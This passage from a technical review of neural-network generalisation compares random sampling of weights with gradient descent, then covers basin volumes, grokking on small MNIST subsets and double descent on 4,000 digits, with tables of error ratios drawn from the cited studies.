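All 2,000 networks used the same 16 images, so even that many networks can't show how the result varies between subsets. Elsewhere in the paper, Peleg and Hein averaged their learning curves over four subsets. They also found the same pattern with 4 and 32 images, with other pairs of digits and with pairs of CIFAR-10 classes such as bird and ship.

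They then widened LeNet from 269 to 43,746 weights on MNIST. This improved SGD but had little effect on Guess and Check, and it did not change how likely a random network was to fit the data. Chiang and colleagues had concluded that width also helps Guess and Check, but that conclusion came from their normalisation, which divides the scores by the product of the layers' overall weight sizes. This product behaves differently in wide and narrow networks.

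Peleg and Hein instead divided by the steepest slope of the scores. Let g(x) be the difference between the two class scores for image x, and let L be the largest rate at which g can change as the image changes. Since g is zero at the decision boundary, an image at distance d from the boundary has |g(x)| ≤ L · d, so |g(x)|/L is a lower bound on the distance for a network of any width. They could only estimate L, from the slopes at the training and test images. Within a fixed bin of this measure, Guess and Check got worse with width, the reverse of the earlier finding. Because the trend depends on the normalisation, Peleg and Hein based their main claims on plain average test accuracy.

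Adding layers hurt Guess and Check and left SGD either unchanged or worse. The paper attributes the effect of depth to the architecture, since the two methods behaved alike, and the benefit of width to SGD.

They also found that the narrowest network did much better when trained on a larger set of 400 images, which it could still fit perfectly. It therefore has weights that fit the small training set and generalise well, but SGD does not find them from the small set alone.

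### Simulations that favour the hypothesis

Guess and Check doesn't work for larger samples, but physicists have methods for estimating the volume of regions too rare to find by chance. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, applied simulation methods from molecular physics to networks with ordinary, continuous weights. For each combination of training loss and test accuracy, they computed the entropy, which is the logarithm of the volume of weight space that gives that combination. At a given training loss, a typical network has the test accuracy with the highest entropy.

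Across four tasks, high-entropy networks generally did better than those trained with SGD and similar methods, with accuracies of 0.76 against 0.68 in one comparison. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in one task it disappeared once the network was wide enough. The journal version, published in April 2026, presents this as a thermodynamic explanation of generalisation, in which networks that generalise occupy more of parameter space at low training loss.

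This is the opposite of what Peleg and Hein found, and the training sets were larger. Yang and colleagues used 250 images from all ten classes of MNIST. On CIFAR-10 they used 2,500 images, but the task was only to distinguish deer from frogs.

The two teams also sampled different sets of networks. Peleg and Hein accepted any network with zero training errors, even one that classified some images correctly by only a small margin. Yang and colleagues looked at networks with low training loss, which excludes those networks. Networks with lower normalised loss generalise better in Chiang and colleagues' data, so this difference alone would favour random sampling in the simulations. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the disagreement this difference explains.

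### Counting networks with the Wang–Landau method

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the conflict came from sample size, so they tested sizes in between. They allowed each weight only two values, +1 or −1, to make the counting exact. Their base network has one convolutional layer, two fully connected layers and 75,958 weights, so there are 2^75,958 possible networks. Let g(A, Q) be the number of these that label A training images and Q test images correctly. When A equals n, the number of training images, the Q with the largest g is the test score that Guess and Check would almost always return.

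They estimated g with an algorithm that the physicists Wang and Landau published in 2001. It takes a random walk through the possible networks and corrects its estimate along the way:

1. Set the estimate of g to 1 for every pair of scores, set a count of visits H to 0 for every pair, and set an update factor f to e ≈ 2.718.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, between three and nine in these experiments, and compute the new scores A′ and Q′.
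3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)). Otherwise keep the old network.
4. At the current pair of scores, multiply g by f and add 1 to H.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the visits are spread almost evenly. A typical rule is that the least-visited pair has at least 80% of the average count. Then reset H to 0 and replace f with its square root.
6. Stop when ln f, which starts at 1 and halves each time, reaches 2^(−17).

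Step 3 makes the walk visit each network with probability proportional to 1/g, so the share of time it spends at a pair of scores is proportional to the true number of networks with those scores divided by the estimate, g. If the walk spends equal time at every pair, the estimate must be proportional to the true number.

The same step moves the walk away from ordinary networks, which get most images wrong, towards the very rare ones that fit all of them. Common scores quickly build up a high estimate, so the walk tends to leave them. If the current pair has an estimate of 100 and the proposed pair has 1, the walk always moves, but it makes the reverse move only one time in a hundred.

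To save time, the team counted only networks with at most five training errors and a test accuracy within a 10-point range around the peak. They found the peak with trial runs, so they could have missed a second peak far outside the range. They also split the range into overlapping windows, gave each window its own walk on its own GPU, and let neighbouring walks swap networks. Runs at n = 300 and 600 still took 274 to 645 hours, because every step requires predictions for the whole test set.

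### Does the advantage of gradient descent diminish?

Pakman and colleagues ran three networks (base, deeper and wider) on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which has greyscale pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST's digits. They drew balanced training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. For comparison, they trained the same binary networks with GD and SGD, using a method that updates a continuous copy of each weight and makes predictions with only its sign.

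For the base network on MNIST, gradient descent's lead over random sampling fell from 30.2 points at 30 images to 16.6 at 300 and 13.5 at 600. Between 30 and 600 images, the lead shrank in all 12 comparisons, across both datasets, three networks and two training methods. The team concluded that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the training set grows. That would explain why Peleg and Hein, who used few images, found a large advantage, while Yang and colleagues, who used more, found none.

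The lead in points nearly always shrinks as errors fall, however, so the ratio of errors is a useful check. Pakman and colleagues do not report ratios, but they follow from the accuracies in their results. These are the figures for the base network on MNIST:

| n | Random-sampling error | GD error | SGD error | Random error ÷ GD error | Random error ÷ SGD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 71.5% | 41.3% | 44.1% | 1.73 | 1.62 |
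| 300 | 33.4% | 16.8% | 21.7% | 1.99 | 1.54 |
| 600 | 25.0% | 11.5% | 18.3% | 2.17 | 1.37 |

Random sampling makes 1.7 times as many mistakes as GD with 30 training images and 2.2 times as many with 600. Compared with SGD, the ratio falls from 1.6 to 1.4. In the same experiment, the advantage of gradient training can therefore grow or shrink as the training set grows, depending on the measure and on whether the comparison is with GD or SGD.

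The other networks show a split between the two datasets.

| Dataset and network | Random ÷ GD, n = 30 | Random ÷ GD, n = 600 | Random ÷ SGD, n = 30 | Random ÷ SGD, n = 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 1.73 | 2.17 | 1.62 | 1.37 |
| MNIST, deeper | 1.57 | 1.87 | 1.31 | 1.36 |
| MNIST, wider | 1.71 | 2.08 | 1.65 | 1.80 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 1.66 | 1.39 | 1.56 | 1.35 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 1.46 | 1.19 | 1.35 | 1.25 |
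| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 1.72 | 1.56 | 1.62 | 1.58 |

On Fashion-MNIST the error ratio falls in every row, so the advantage diminishes whether measured by the ratio or by the gap in points. On MNIST the ratio to GD rises for all three networks, and the ratio to SGD falls only for the base network. "Diminishing advantage" is therefore a fair summary of the gaps in points and of the Fashion-MNIST results, but not of the MNIST error ratios.

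SGD is also a weaker baseline than GD. On MNIST it did worse than GD in all nine comparisons, and its scores varied much more. For the base network at 600 images, they varied by ±4.1 points, against ±0.5 for GD. The team used one learning rate at every sample size. If SGD was poorly tuned at 600 images, the narrow gap between it and random sampling reflects poor training more than good random sampling, as it did for Chiang and colleagues.

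Even where the ratio falls, it falls slowly. If the base network's curves on Fashion-MNIST kept the slopes they had between 30 and 600 images, random sampling would catch up with GD at about 140,000 images, more than twice the size of the full training set. The same extrapolation gives about 7,000 images for the deeper network and about a billion for the wider one. These estimates are so far apart that we can't determine from 30 to 600 images where the curves meet, or whether they do.

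Sample size doesn't neatly separate the earlier studies either.

| Study | Weights | Classes | Training images | Better in the main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | Continuous | 2 | 2–32 | About equal |
| Peleg and Hein | Continuous | 2 | Up to 32, with some runs at 128 | SGD |
| Yang and colleagues, MNIST | Continuous | 10 | 250 | Typical networks |
| Yang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Continuous | 2 | 2,500 | Typical networks |
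| Pakman and colleagues | Binary | 10 | 30, 300, 600 | GD and SGD |

Pakman and colleagues place Yang's experiments in the high-sample regime, but Yang's ten-class MNIST run used only 250 images, fewer than two of the three sample sizes Pakman's team tested. With 300 MNIST images, Pakman's team found gradient descent ahead by 8 to 17 points. A difference of 50 images can't explain why gradient descent was behind in Yang's run and well ahead in theirs. The kind of weights, the cut-off for counting a network as trained, or the quality of the gradient training must also matter.

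Pakman and colleagues also found from their counts that fitting networks become more alike as n grows, with the peak in g getting sharper for every network and dataset they tried. They take this as a sign that the architecture increasingly decides the outcome. But for the base network on MNIST at 600 images, the peak is at 75.0%, while GD reaches 88.5%. Because g falls so steeply on either side of the peak, networks as good as GD's must be extremely rare among those that fit. The volume hypothesis therefore still fails for binary networks on MNIST at this size.

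### How basins change with more data

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, used "volume" to mean the size of the basin around each trained network, and tracked how it changes with the number of training images. Pakman and colleagues used the word differently, asking what share of the networks that fit the training data generalise well.

To estimate the volume of the basin around a trained network, they moved from its weights in a random direction until the training loss passed 0.1, and recorded the distance r. They repeated this for 500 directions. In a space of N weights, the volume of the basin is roughly proportional to the average of r^N. When N is in the thousands, this average depends almost entirely on the longest distance. If N is 10,000 and r is 10% longer in one direction than in another, r^N is about 10^414 times as large.

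They trained networks on between 0.1% and 100% of each dataset, which for MNIST is 60 to 60,000 images, and then measured the size of each network's basin using only the loss on the smallest subset. The network trained on 60 digits had a much larger basin than the one trained on 60,000, although both fit the 60 digits. The network with the smaller basin had much higher test accuracy, at 97.7% against 67.5%.

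This supports the volume hypothesis's prediction that gradient training ends up in the larger basin, but undermines the idea that larger basins hold better networks, since the larger basin here held the worse one. Adding training images shrinks the basins of networks that fit only the small subset, until a basin that was comparatively small becomes the largest left, and training then finds it. This matches Peleg and Hein's narrow network, which had good weights that SGD could not find from a few images.

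When Fan and colleagues added wrongly labelled images to the training set, the basins shrank even more and the networks generalised badly. Most small basins probably lead to poor generalisation, and a method that simply looked for them would do worse.

The longest distance also followed a power law in the number of training images, r ∝ n^α, over a thousandfold range.

| Network | α, MNIST | α, CIFAR-10 |
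|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | −0.18 | −0.34 |
| Convolutional | −0.09 | −0.23 |

Training a fully connected network on a thousand times as many images shrinks r to about 28% of its original length on MNIST and to about 10% on CIFAR-10. The architecture better suited to images has the gentler slope on both datasets. The pattern did not hold on two small synthetic tasks, where the basins that training found at larger sample sizes were no longer the largest, perhaps because many small basins together can fill more space than a few big ones.

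The measurement has known weaknesses. It counts only the part of a basin that straight lines from the trained network can reach, and one lucky direction can make a narrow basin look wide. Rescaling the layers can also change many measures of this kind without changing the network's predictions. Fan and colleagues argue that the differences between their networks are larger than these errors, and they got the same trends with 50 directions as with 500. A more basic limit is that they measured only networks produced by gradient training, so their results show which basins gradient training reaches but not what a random draw from all networks that fit the data would give.

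### Width and depth in a case with proofs

Researchers can settle some of these questions theoretically in simpler models. Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied matrix factorisation, where the learner sees some entries of a table of numbers and predicts the rest by representing the table as a product of several matrices. These matrices act like the layers of a network. The number of matrices is the depth, and their inner dimension is the width.

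They proved that Guess and Check generalises worse as the width grows, which makes this the first standard setting where it is provably inferior to gradient descent. They also proved that it generalises better as the depth grows. A likely reason is that the product of two very wide random matrices has almost independent entries, so the visible entries give almost no information about the hidden ones. In a product of many random matrices, a few patterns tend to account for most of the entries.

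The image experiments do not agree with this, or with each other.

| Study | Effect of more width on random sampling | Effect of more depth on random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein, two-class images | Almost none | Worse |
| Pakman and colleagues, ten-class images | Usually 1 to 2 points better | Mixed |
| Alexander and colleagues, matrix factorisation | Worse | Better |

Pakman and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that such differences come from the particular networks and datasets. If so, a result about width or depth from one small experiment is a poor guide to the next. The proofs show that whether gradient descent is needed for generalisation can depend on the architecture, but they don't show whether it is needed for a convolutional network on digits.

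### The measurement that is missing

No one has directly sampled ordinary networks with continuous weights that fit about 1,000 or more images from all ten classes. Guess and Check would need too many draws to do this. Even if a random network had an independent 90% chance of classifying each training image correctly, only about one network in 6 × 10^45 would fit all 1,000.

Estimates at that size will therefore have to be indirect, like those of Yang and colleagues and Pakman and colleagues. The most useful study would apply one such method to a single continuous-weight network at several sample sizes, say 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 digits, and count typical networks both at zero training error and at low training loss. That would separate the effect of sample size from the effect of the cut-off. The study should tune GD and SGD at every size, since an untuned optimiser has already produced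 one false tie, and it should use several subsets per size. Pakman and colleagues give a spread for their GD and SGD scores but none for random sampling, so readers can't tell how much the 13.5-point gap at 600 digits would change with a different 600.

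## Delayed generalisation on 1,000 handwritten digits

Peleg and Hein found that oversized initial weights had stalled SGD in the Guess and Check experiments. Networks that start this way fit their training images quickly but do badly on new ones. With enough further training, though, test accuracy sometimes improves, many thousands of steps after training accuracy has reached 100%. Researchers call this grokking. On MNIST they produce it deliberately, usually with 1,000 digits and enlarged initial weights, to test competing theories of how networks generalise.

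### Grokking in small arithmetic tasks

Power and colleagues first described grokking in 2022, in networks that learned tables of arithmetic. A typical task is addition modulo a number such as 53, where sums wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 50 + 10 = 7. The network trains on some of the table's entries and has to fill in the rest. It soon gets every training entry right while doing little better than guessing on the others, and much later it gets nearly all of the others right too.

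Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, studied a simpler case, the ordinary addition of numbers from 0 to 9. Their model gives each number i a position E_i, which is a short list of adjustable values. It adds the positions of the two numbers and passes the result to a small network that names the sum. Suppose that 6 + 8 is in the training set and 5 + 9 is not. If training arranges the positions so that

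E₅ + E₉ = E₆ + E₈

then the small network receives the same input for both sums and answers 14 to both. Generalising therefore depends on the numbers settling into a regular arrangement, such as equal steps along a line. Every pair of training sums with the same total pushes them towards it. With less than about 40% of the 55 possible sums, the training set usually has too few such pairs to fix the arrangement. Above that threshold, more training sums make the numbers settle faster.

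The team sorted training runs by whether training and test accuracy passed 90% within 100,000 steps. They counted a run as grokking if both did and test accuracy passed 90% at least 1,000 steps after training accuracy. These runs lay between those that generalised promptly and those that only memorised, so the team suspected that grokking came from poorly chosen settings. The delay disappeared when they trained a transformer on modular addition with strong dropout.

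### The recipe for MNIST

MNIST networks don't normally show delayed generalisation. Liu and colleagues induced it by cutting the training set to a random 1,000 digits and multiplying the usual initial weights by a constant greater than 1. Later versions of the recipe use a constant between 6 and 9. The rest of the set-up is a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 200 units, a squared-error loss, and AdamW, a relative of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight and applies weight decay separately.

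The network has about 199 weights for each training image, so it memorises the training set easily. The team found that the time needed to generalise rose steeply once the training set fell below a certain size.

The enlarged weights give the network a bad starting point. Each layer multiplies the scale of the signal, so enlarging the weights eightfold in three layers makes the outputs roughly 8³ = 512 times as large. The squared-error loss is lowest when the output is 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the other nine, so the network has to cancel these large random outputs. It can do so on the 1,000 training digits by changing its weights slightly, but much of the random output probably remains on digits it has not seen.

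Weight decay then keeps slowly shrinking the weights after the network has fitted the training set. With enough weight decay, Liu and colleagues could remove the delay on MNIST, as they had on arithmetic tasks.

The improvement on MNIST was also less complete than on arithmetic. The team counted an MNIST run as having generalised once its test accuracy passed 60%, a much lower threshold than they used for arithmetic. Ordinary networks trained on 1,000 digits reach about 90%, so a run can count as grokking while making about four times as many errors as an ordinary network.

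### Weight size as the explanation

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, proposed that the delay comes from a mismatch between training loss and test loss. They compared these losses across networks with different weight norms, where the weight norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. To see how loss depends on the norm alone, they kept it fixed during training by rescaling the weights after every step. Training loss is high for small norms and close to zero for all large ones, forming an L-shaped curve. Test loss forms a U-shaped curve, high at both ends and lowest in between.

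A network that starts with a large norm therefore finds a nearby solution that fits the training set, at a norm where test loss is high. The training loss is then almost flat, so its gradient hardly moves the network. Weight decay slowly shrinks the weights until they reach the norm where test loss is low. For learning rate η and weight-decay strength λ,

number of steps ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / (ηλ)

Here w₀ is the initial norm and w_c the norm at which the network generalises. In one MNIST experiment, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark enlarged the weights ninefold and used a learning rate of 0.001. If the network generalises at about the standard norm, the formula gives 2,200 steps for λ = 1 and 22,000 for λ = 0.1. The measured delay was roughly proportional to 1/λ over that range. Stronger weight decay disrupted training, and with weaker decay the network generalised sooner than the formula predicts. The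 researchers suggest that training has some other built-in tendency towards simpler solutions.

The same pattern appeared in a small synthetic task with 100 training examples. Networks initialised at twice the standard scale did not generalise without weight decay, generalised late with λ = 0.03 and generalised quickly with λ = 1. Those initialised at half the standard scale generalised quickly whatever the weight decay.

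This account also suggests why ordinary MNIST training shows no delay, since the standard initial norm is already in the low part of the U. But arithmetic networks grok from a standard initialisation. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark acknowledge that enlarging the weights is "a bit artificial" and does not explain this difference, which they attribute to how much each task depends on learning new features. They estimate that good features raise test accuracy from about 95% to 100% on MNIST, and from chance level to 100% on arithmetic.

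To check this, they blended each MNIST image with a perfectly informative one in which every pixel was proportional to the label. Even then, the training and test loss on the full dataset changed little, so the raw pixels must already be close to a good representation. Grokking on MNIST may therefore have a different cause from grokking on arithmetic, even though the accuracy curves look alike.

### Delays without shrinking weights

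Later experiments show that delayed generalisation doesn't require the weights to shrink. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, used the MNIST recipe with weights enlarged eightfold and no weight decay. Test accuracy began to rise after about 100,000 steps and peaked at about a million, while the weight norm grew. The formula above gives an infinite delay for this setup.

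In *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026) also enlarged the weights eightfold and trained a slightly different network on 1,000 digits. They saw a delay with all three optimisers they compared, whether the weight norm grew, shrank or stayed about the same. Weight decay can set the length of the delay, as the *Omnigrok* experiments show, but it can't be the only cause.

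Kumar and colleagues proposed instead, in 2023, that grokking is a change from "lazy" to "rich" training. When a network's outputs are very large, tiny relative changes in its weights are enough to fit the training digits. In this lazy phase, its features barely change and it behaves like a neural tangent kernel model. In the later rich phase, its features change enough for it to generalise.

Jiang and colleagues tested a consequence of this idea. In the lazy phase, the training error splits into independent components, and gradient descent shrinks each one at a rate set by a number k that the kernel determines. If one component has k = 100 and another k = 0.01, the first shrinks 10,000 times as fast. The Levenberg–Marquardt method uses the curvature of the loss to even out the rates, replacing k with

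k / (k + μ)

where μ is a small constant. With μ = 0.01, the two rates become 0.9999 and 0.5, which differ only by a factor of two. If slow components prolong the lazy phase, this method should shorten the delay.

The method shortened the delay, but the network reached a lower final test accuracy than with ordinary optimisers. Switching to AdamW after 2,000 steps recovered the lost accuracy. Results varied little across five more seeds. The shorter delay fits the lazy-to-rich account, though a faster optimiser could shorten it for other reasons. The lower final accuracy also means that escaping the slow components is not enough to generalise well.

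### Most classifiers use a different loss

The delay on MNIST largely disappears with cross-entropy, the loss most classifiers train with, which is based on the probability of the correct label. Jiang and colleagues could produce the delay with cross-entropy only by cutting the training set to 200 digits and enlarging the initial weights a hundredfold. Test accuracy then stayed at about 55% before rising to about 75%.

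Very large initial scores probably stalled training here, as they did in Peleg and Hein's runs. The training loss fell to zero within numerical precision, which left no gradient. After that, only weight decay changed the network, which is why all the optimisers behaved alike. *Omnigrok* therefore seems to be right about the cause of the delay with cross-entropy, but its account is incomplete with squared error. The final accuracy of 75% is also about what ordinary training would give, since extending the slope of Lee and colleagues' learning curve down to 200 digits gives roughly 77% to 83%.

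### Late collapse of test accuracy

Prakash and Martin trained their network on 1,000 images, 100 of each digit, for 10 million steps, about ten times as long as it took to reach its best test accuracy. With batches of 200, that is two million passes through the images. Training accuracy stayed perfect, but test accuracy fell from its peak, a stage they call "anti-grokking". In their abstract, they describe this as a collapse to chance, which would be 10% with ten classes, but their MNIST curve ends at about 50%. In their modular-addition experiment, average test accuracy fell from 97% to 68%, also far above chance.

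With a weight decay of 0.01, test accuracy dipped only slightly and then held steady, so the collapse depends heavily on leaving out weight decay. The two settings would look similar if training stopped at the peak. Anyone using the recipe to compare training methods should report when and why they stopped the runs.

Prakash and Martin looked for a warning sign in the weights. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix to destroy any pattern among them. They then compared the shuffled matrix's eigenvalues, which measure how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions, with the range that theory predicts for random matrices. An eigenvalue far outside this range means that a few weights have become extremely large. They call such eigenvalues "correlation traps".

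| Weight decay | Layer | Traps at 100,000 steps | Traps at 1 million steps | Traps at 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | First | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| None | Second | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | First | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 0.01 | Second | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The traps appeared in the same period as the collapse. The first layer had developed patterns shaped like digits, one resembling an 8, which suggests that the network had begun to store particular training images. But traps also appeared with weight decay, where test accuracy hardly fell, so a few traps do not show that a network has stopped generalising. No one has yet shown that removing the traps restores the accuracy.

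Their second sign is an exponent α that describes how quickly the number of large eigenvalues tails off. According to the theory, a layer generalises best at α = 2 and overfits below that. In the runs without weight decay, the average α fell from 4.0 before grokking to 2.9 at the peak and 1.1 after the collapse. The fall below 2 fits the theory, but 2.9 at the peak is some way above the predicted optimum.

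### Does the network learn better features?

Chou, Uzdelewicz et al. (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, asked whether MNIST networks grok because their features improve. They treated the last layer as a "readout" and the earlier layers as an "encoder" that produces the features. At many points during training, they froze the encoder and trained a new readout, called a linear probe, with strong weight decay. The probe's accuracy shows how useful the features are, however well the network's own readout uses them.

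The researchers also projected the features onto random directions and found the smallest number of directions that kept pairs of classes separable by a flat boundary. A smaller number means the classes are better separated.

In arithmetic tasks, the features improved gradually from early in training. About 5% to 50% of the total improvement, measured on test examples, came before test accuracy started to rise. This contradicts a strict version of the lazy-to-rich account, in which the features hardly change until then.

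On MNIST, the features got worse before test accuracy rose. The probe's accuracy fell and the number of dimensions needed went up. The network's own readout also had a much larger generalisation gap than the probe. Chou and colleagues therefore call this example spurious grokking and attribute the delay to a poorly fitted readout on top of deteriorating features.

Their run ended at about 80% test accuracy, which they compare with nearly 98% for a support vector machine, a standard classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between classes. They don't give the support vector machine's training-set size, but 98% is closer to what networks reach with 10,000 digits than with 1,000. The grokking run makes about ten times as many errors as the support vector machine, but only about twice as many as a network with the usual 90% accuracy for 1,000 digits. The smaller gap is still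 enough to show that the recipe handicaps the network.

The weight-decay formula gives another reason to doubt that shrinking weights explain this run. With λ = 0.0002, a learning rate of 0.001 and weights enlarged sixfold, weight decay alone would need about 9 million steps to bring the weights back to the standard scale. The run lasted 1 million steps, over which weight decay alone shrinks them by only 18%. The run's final accuracy may have been low partly because the weights were still too large.

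### Which change causes the delay

Chou and colleagues report that the delay disappears under standard training, but their control run differed in several ways. It used the standard initial scale, 10,000 digits instead of 1,000, and 1,000 epochs instead of 200,000, so it ran for one-twentieth as many steps. The comparison shows that the full setup produces a delay, but not whether the initial scale or the number of digits is responsible.

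| Study | Digits | Initial scale | Loss | Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Michaud and Tegmark | 1,000 | 9 | Squared error | 0.1 to 1 | Delay proportional to 1/λ |
| Jiang and colleagues | 1,000 | 8 | Squared error | 0.1 (AdamW) | Delay |
| Jiang and colleagues | 200 | 100 | Cross-entropy | 0.01 | Late rise from 55% to 75% |
| Prakash and Martin | 1,000 | 8 | Squared error | None | Delay, then fall to about 50% |
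| Prakash and Martin | 1,000 | 8 | Squared error | 0.01 | Late peak, then slight dip |
| Chou and colleagues | 1,000 | 6 | Squared error | 0.0002 | Delay, ending at about 80% |
| Chou and colleagues, control | 10,000 | 1 | Squared error | 0.0002 | No delay |

Every run with a delay has both a small training set and enlarged weights. *Omnigrok* comes closest to separating the two, because its maps of MNIST error vary the weight norm and the number of training digits independently. With the number of digits fixed, raising the norm above its standard value keeps training error low but increases test error, which creates the conditions for a delay. Adding digits at the higher norm reduces test error. So a small training set is probably not enough by itself, and enlarged weights matter less as the training set grows.

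These maps come from networks held at a fixed norm, however, so they can't show how long a delay lasts in ordinary training. A clean test would train four groups of networks, combining 1,000 or 10,000 digits with an initial scale of 1 or 8, for the same number of steps and with the same weight decay. It would use several random subsets of each size and tune the learning rate for each group. If a delay appeared only with 1,000 digits and a scale of 8, it would require both the small training set and the large initial weights. If it also appeared with 10,000 digits and a scale of 8, the initial weights would be the main cause, and the small training set would mostly make the delay longer or easier to see.

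Chou and colleagues cut their test set to the size of the training set, so the grokking run had only 1,000 test digits. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points. This is small compared with the rise in accuracy they studied, but it could make it harder to tell when the rise begins.

### The case for artificial conditions

The recipe is useful partly because it exaggerates the delay between fitting the training digits and learning to classify new ones. In ordinary training, a network does both at nearly the same time, so it is hard to tell which changes inside it matter for each. When the delay is long, researchers can change one ingredient, such as the optimiser or the weight decay, and see whether the timing of fitting or of generalisation changes.

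Prakash and Martin's run without weight decay rules out shrinking weights as a necessary cause of delayed generalisation, and the probe measurements are evidence against better features explaining the delay on MNIST. The experiments also take little compute to repeat. A million-step run takes roughly 30 to 60 minutes on one Nvidia A100, and Prakash and Martin's 10 million steps took about 11 hours on a much weaker card.

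An explanation that is right about the recipe used to induce grokking can still be wrong about ordinary networks. Chou and colleagues accept that inducing grokking can help build understanding, but warn that it can mislead if the recipe itself hinders learning. The MNIST results support their warning, since the features deteriorate and the network ends up less accurate than one trained normally on the same number of digits. A theory of generalisation that predicts the delay on MNIST has therefore been shown to work for networks that start badly, but it still needs to predict the accuracy of networks that start well.

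### Grokking in ordinary and large-scale training

Evidence for grokking outside arithmetic often depends on similar interventions. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark produced a weak delay by training a network on 1,000 film reviews with its weights enlarged sixfold. The network fitted the reviews within about 100 steps and began to generalise at about step 1,000. They also produced a weak delay in predicting a molecular property, using 200 training examples and weights enlarged threefold. Neither task showed a delay at the standard weight scale.

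In 2022 they had seen no clear sign of grokking in large language models, and suggested that language may have no single tidy representation for a model to discover late in training. In 2026, Chou and colleagues still wrote that clean and extreme forms of grokking typically do not arise in real-world training. Neither statement rules out milder delays, or delays on particular skills that a model's overall test score would hide.

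Prakash and Martin looked for signs of late collapse in gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two large language models that OpenAI released with public weights. Both had an unusual number of layers with α below 2, as well as correlation traps. The researchers suggest that these could harm the models in unpredictable ways, but they did not show that either model had lost any ability during training. Checking this would require testing saved copies of a model from different stages of training on the same questions, to see whether its scores fell as the outliers appeared.

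## Testing double descent, complexity measures and generalisation bounds

The networks in the grokking and Guess and Check experiments mostly have far more weights than they need to fit their training images. A network with just enough weights can do worse on new images than a smaller or larger one. Researchers call this pattern double descent, and one of its best-known demonstrations uses 4,000 MNIST digits.

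### The peak on 4,000 digits

Statistics textbooks describe a U-shaped curve in which test error falls as a model grows and captures more of the real pattern, then rises as the model starts to fit accidents of the sample. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) showed that the error peaks near the interpolation threshold and then falls again as the model keeps growing, typically below its earlier minimum.

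Their network has one layer of H hidden units between the 784 pixels and the ten outputs, so it has 785 × H + 10 × (H + 1) = 795H + 10 weights. They trained it with a squared-error loss, which sets a target for each output, so fitting 4,000 digits exactly means matching 4,000 × 10 = 40,000 targets. This should take roughly one weight per target, and the threshold did appear at about 40,000 weights, or 50 hidden units.

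| Training digits | Targets to match | Hidden units at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 13 |
| 4,000 | 40,000 | 50 |
| 60,000 | 600,000 | 755 |

Training on a subset of 4,000 MNIST digits makes the double descent peak much easier to reach. The number of weights at the threshold grows in proportion to the number of images, so one pass through the training set takes about 225 times as much computation with all 60,000 digits as with the subset. Finding the peak also takes many runs, because it covers only a narrow range of network sizes. Anyone who skips this range would conclude that larger networks are simply better. Belkin and colleagues trained for up to 6,000 epochs and repeated each experiment five times.

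Small networks also tend to get stuck during training, which can hide the peak. Below the threshold, the researchers therefore started each network from the trained weights of a smaller one. When they started every network from random weights instead, the results varied more, but the peak was still visible.

The cause is easiest to see in a simpler model with random features. Its hidden weights stay fixed and only the output weights change, so the best fit has an exact solution. With 10,000 training digits, the threshold is at 10,000 features, because each output has one weight per feature and one target per digit. A model of that size did no better than guessing. It has essentially one way to fit the training digits, and that solution needs very large weights. With more features, many solutions fit exactly, and the method gives the one with the smallest weights, which is a smoother function.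 In a toy example with ten data points, the size of the weights, scaled for the number of features, fell from 695 with 40 features to 159 with 4,000.

### Label noise and the missing peak

The peak doesn't always appear on clean data. Gu, Zheng and Aste (2023), in *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent*, trained networks of the same shape on 4,000 digits, but with cross-entropy loss. Test error fell steadily as the networks grew, with only a change in slope near the threshold. When they gave random labels to 10% or 20% of the training digits, a clear peak appeared. Bornschein and colleagues also saw only a faint trace of the peak in their small-subset experiments.

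The threshold moved too. In Gu's clean runs, training error reached nearly zero at about 15 hidden units, or 12,000 weights, which is less than a third of 40,000. This makes sense because a network only has to give the right digit the highest score, not match ten exact numbers. The rule of ten weights per digit therefore applies to exact fits with squared error. To find the peak with cross-entropy, it is better to locate the threshold from the training error.

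*Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) explains the effect of label noise by splitting test error into bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains after averaging the predictions of networks trained on many different training sets. Variance is how much the predictions change from one training set to another. As networks grow, bias falls steadily, while variance rises to a maximum and then falls. Label noise increases the variance. If the rise in variance outweighs the fall in bias, test error has a peak, and otherwise it just falls.

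Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, give a similar intuition. At the threshold, effectively only one network fits the training set, so fitting even a few wrong labels spoils its predictions everywhere. A larger network can fit the wrong labels and still do well on other images. Gu's team found some evidence for this when they used their trained networks' features to find the nearest correctly labelled neighbours of each mislabelled training digit. In wide networks, those neighbours tended to belong to the digit's true class, so the network seemed to fit the wrong label as a local exception.

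Nakkiran's team trained ResNet-18s of many widths on CIFAR-10. Test error levelled off near the interpolation threshold with clean labels and peaked there with noisy ones. The team regards label noise as a stand-in for anything that makes a task hard for the model. They also found a peak without added noise on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

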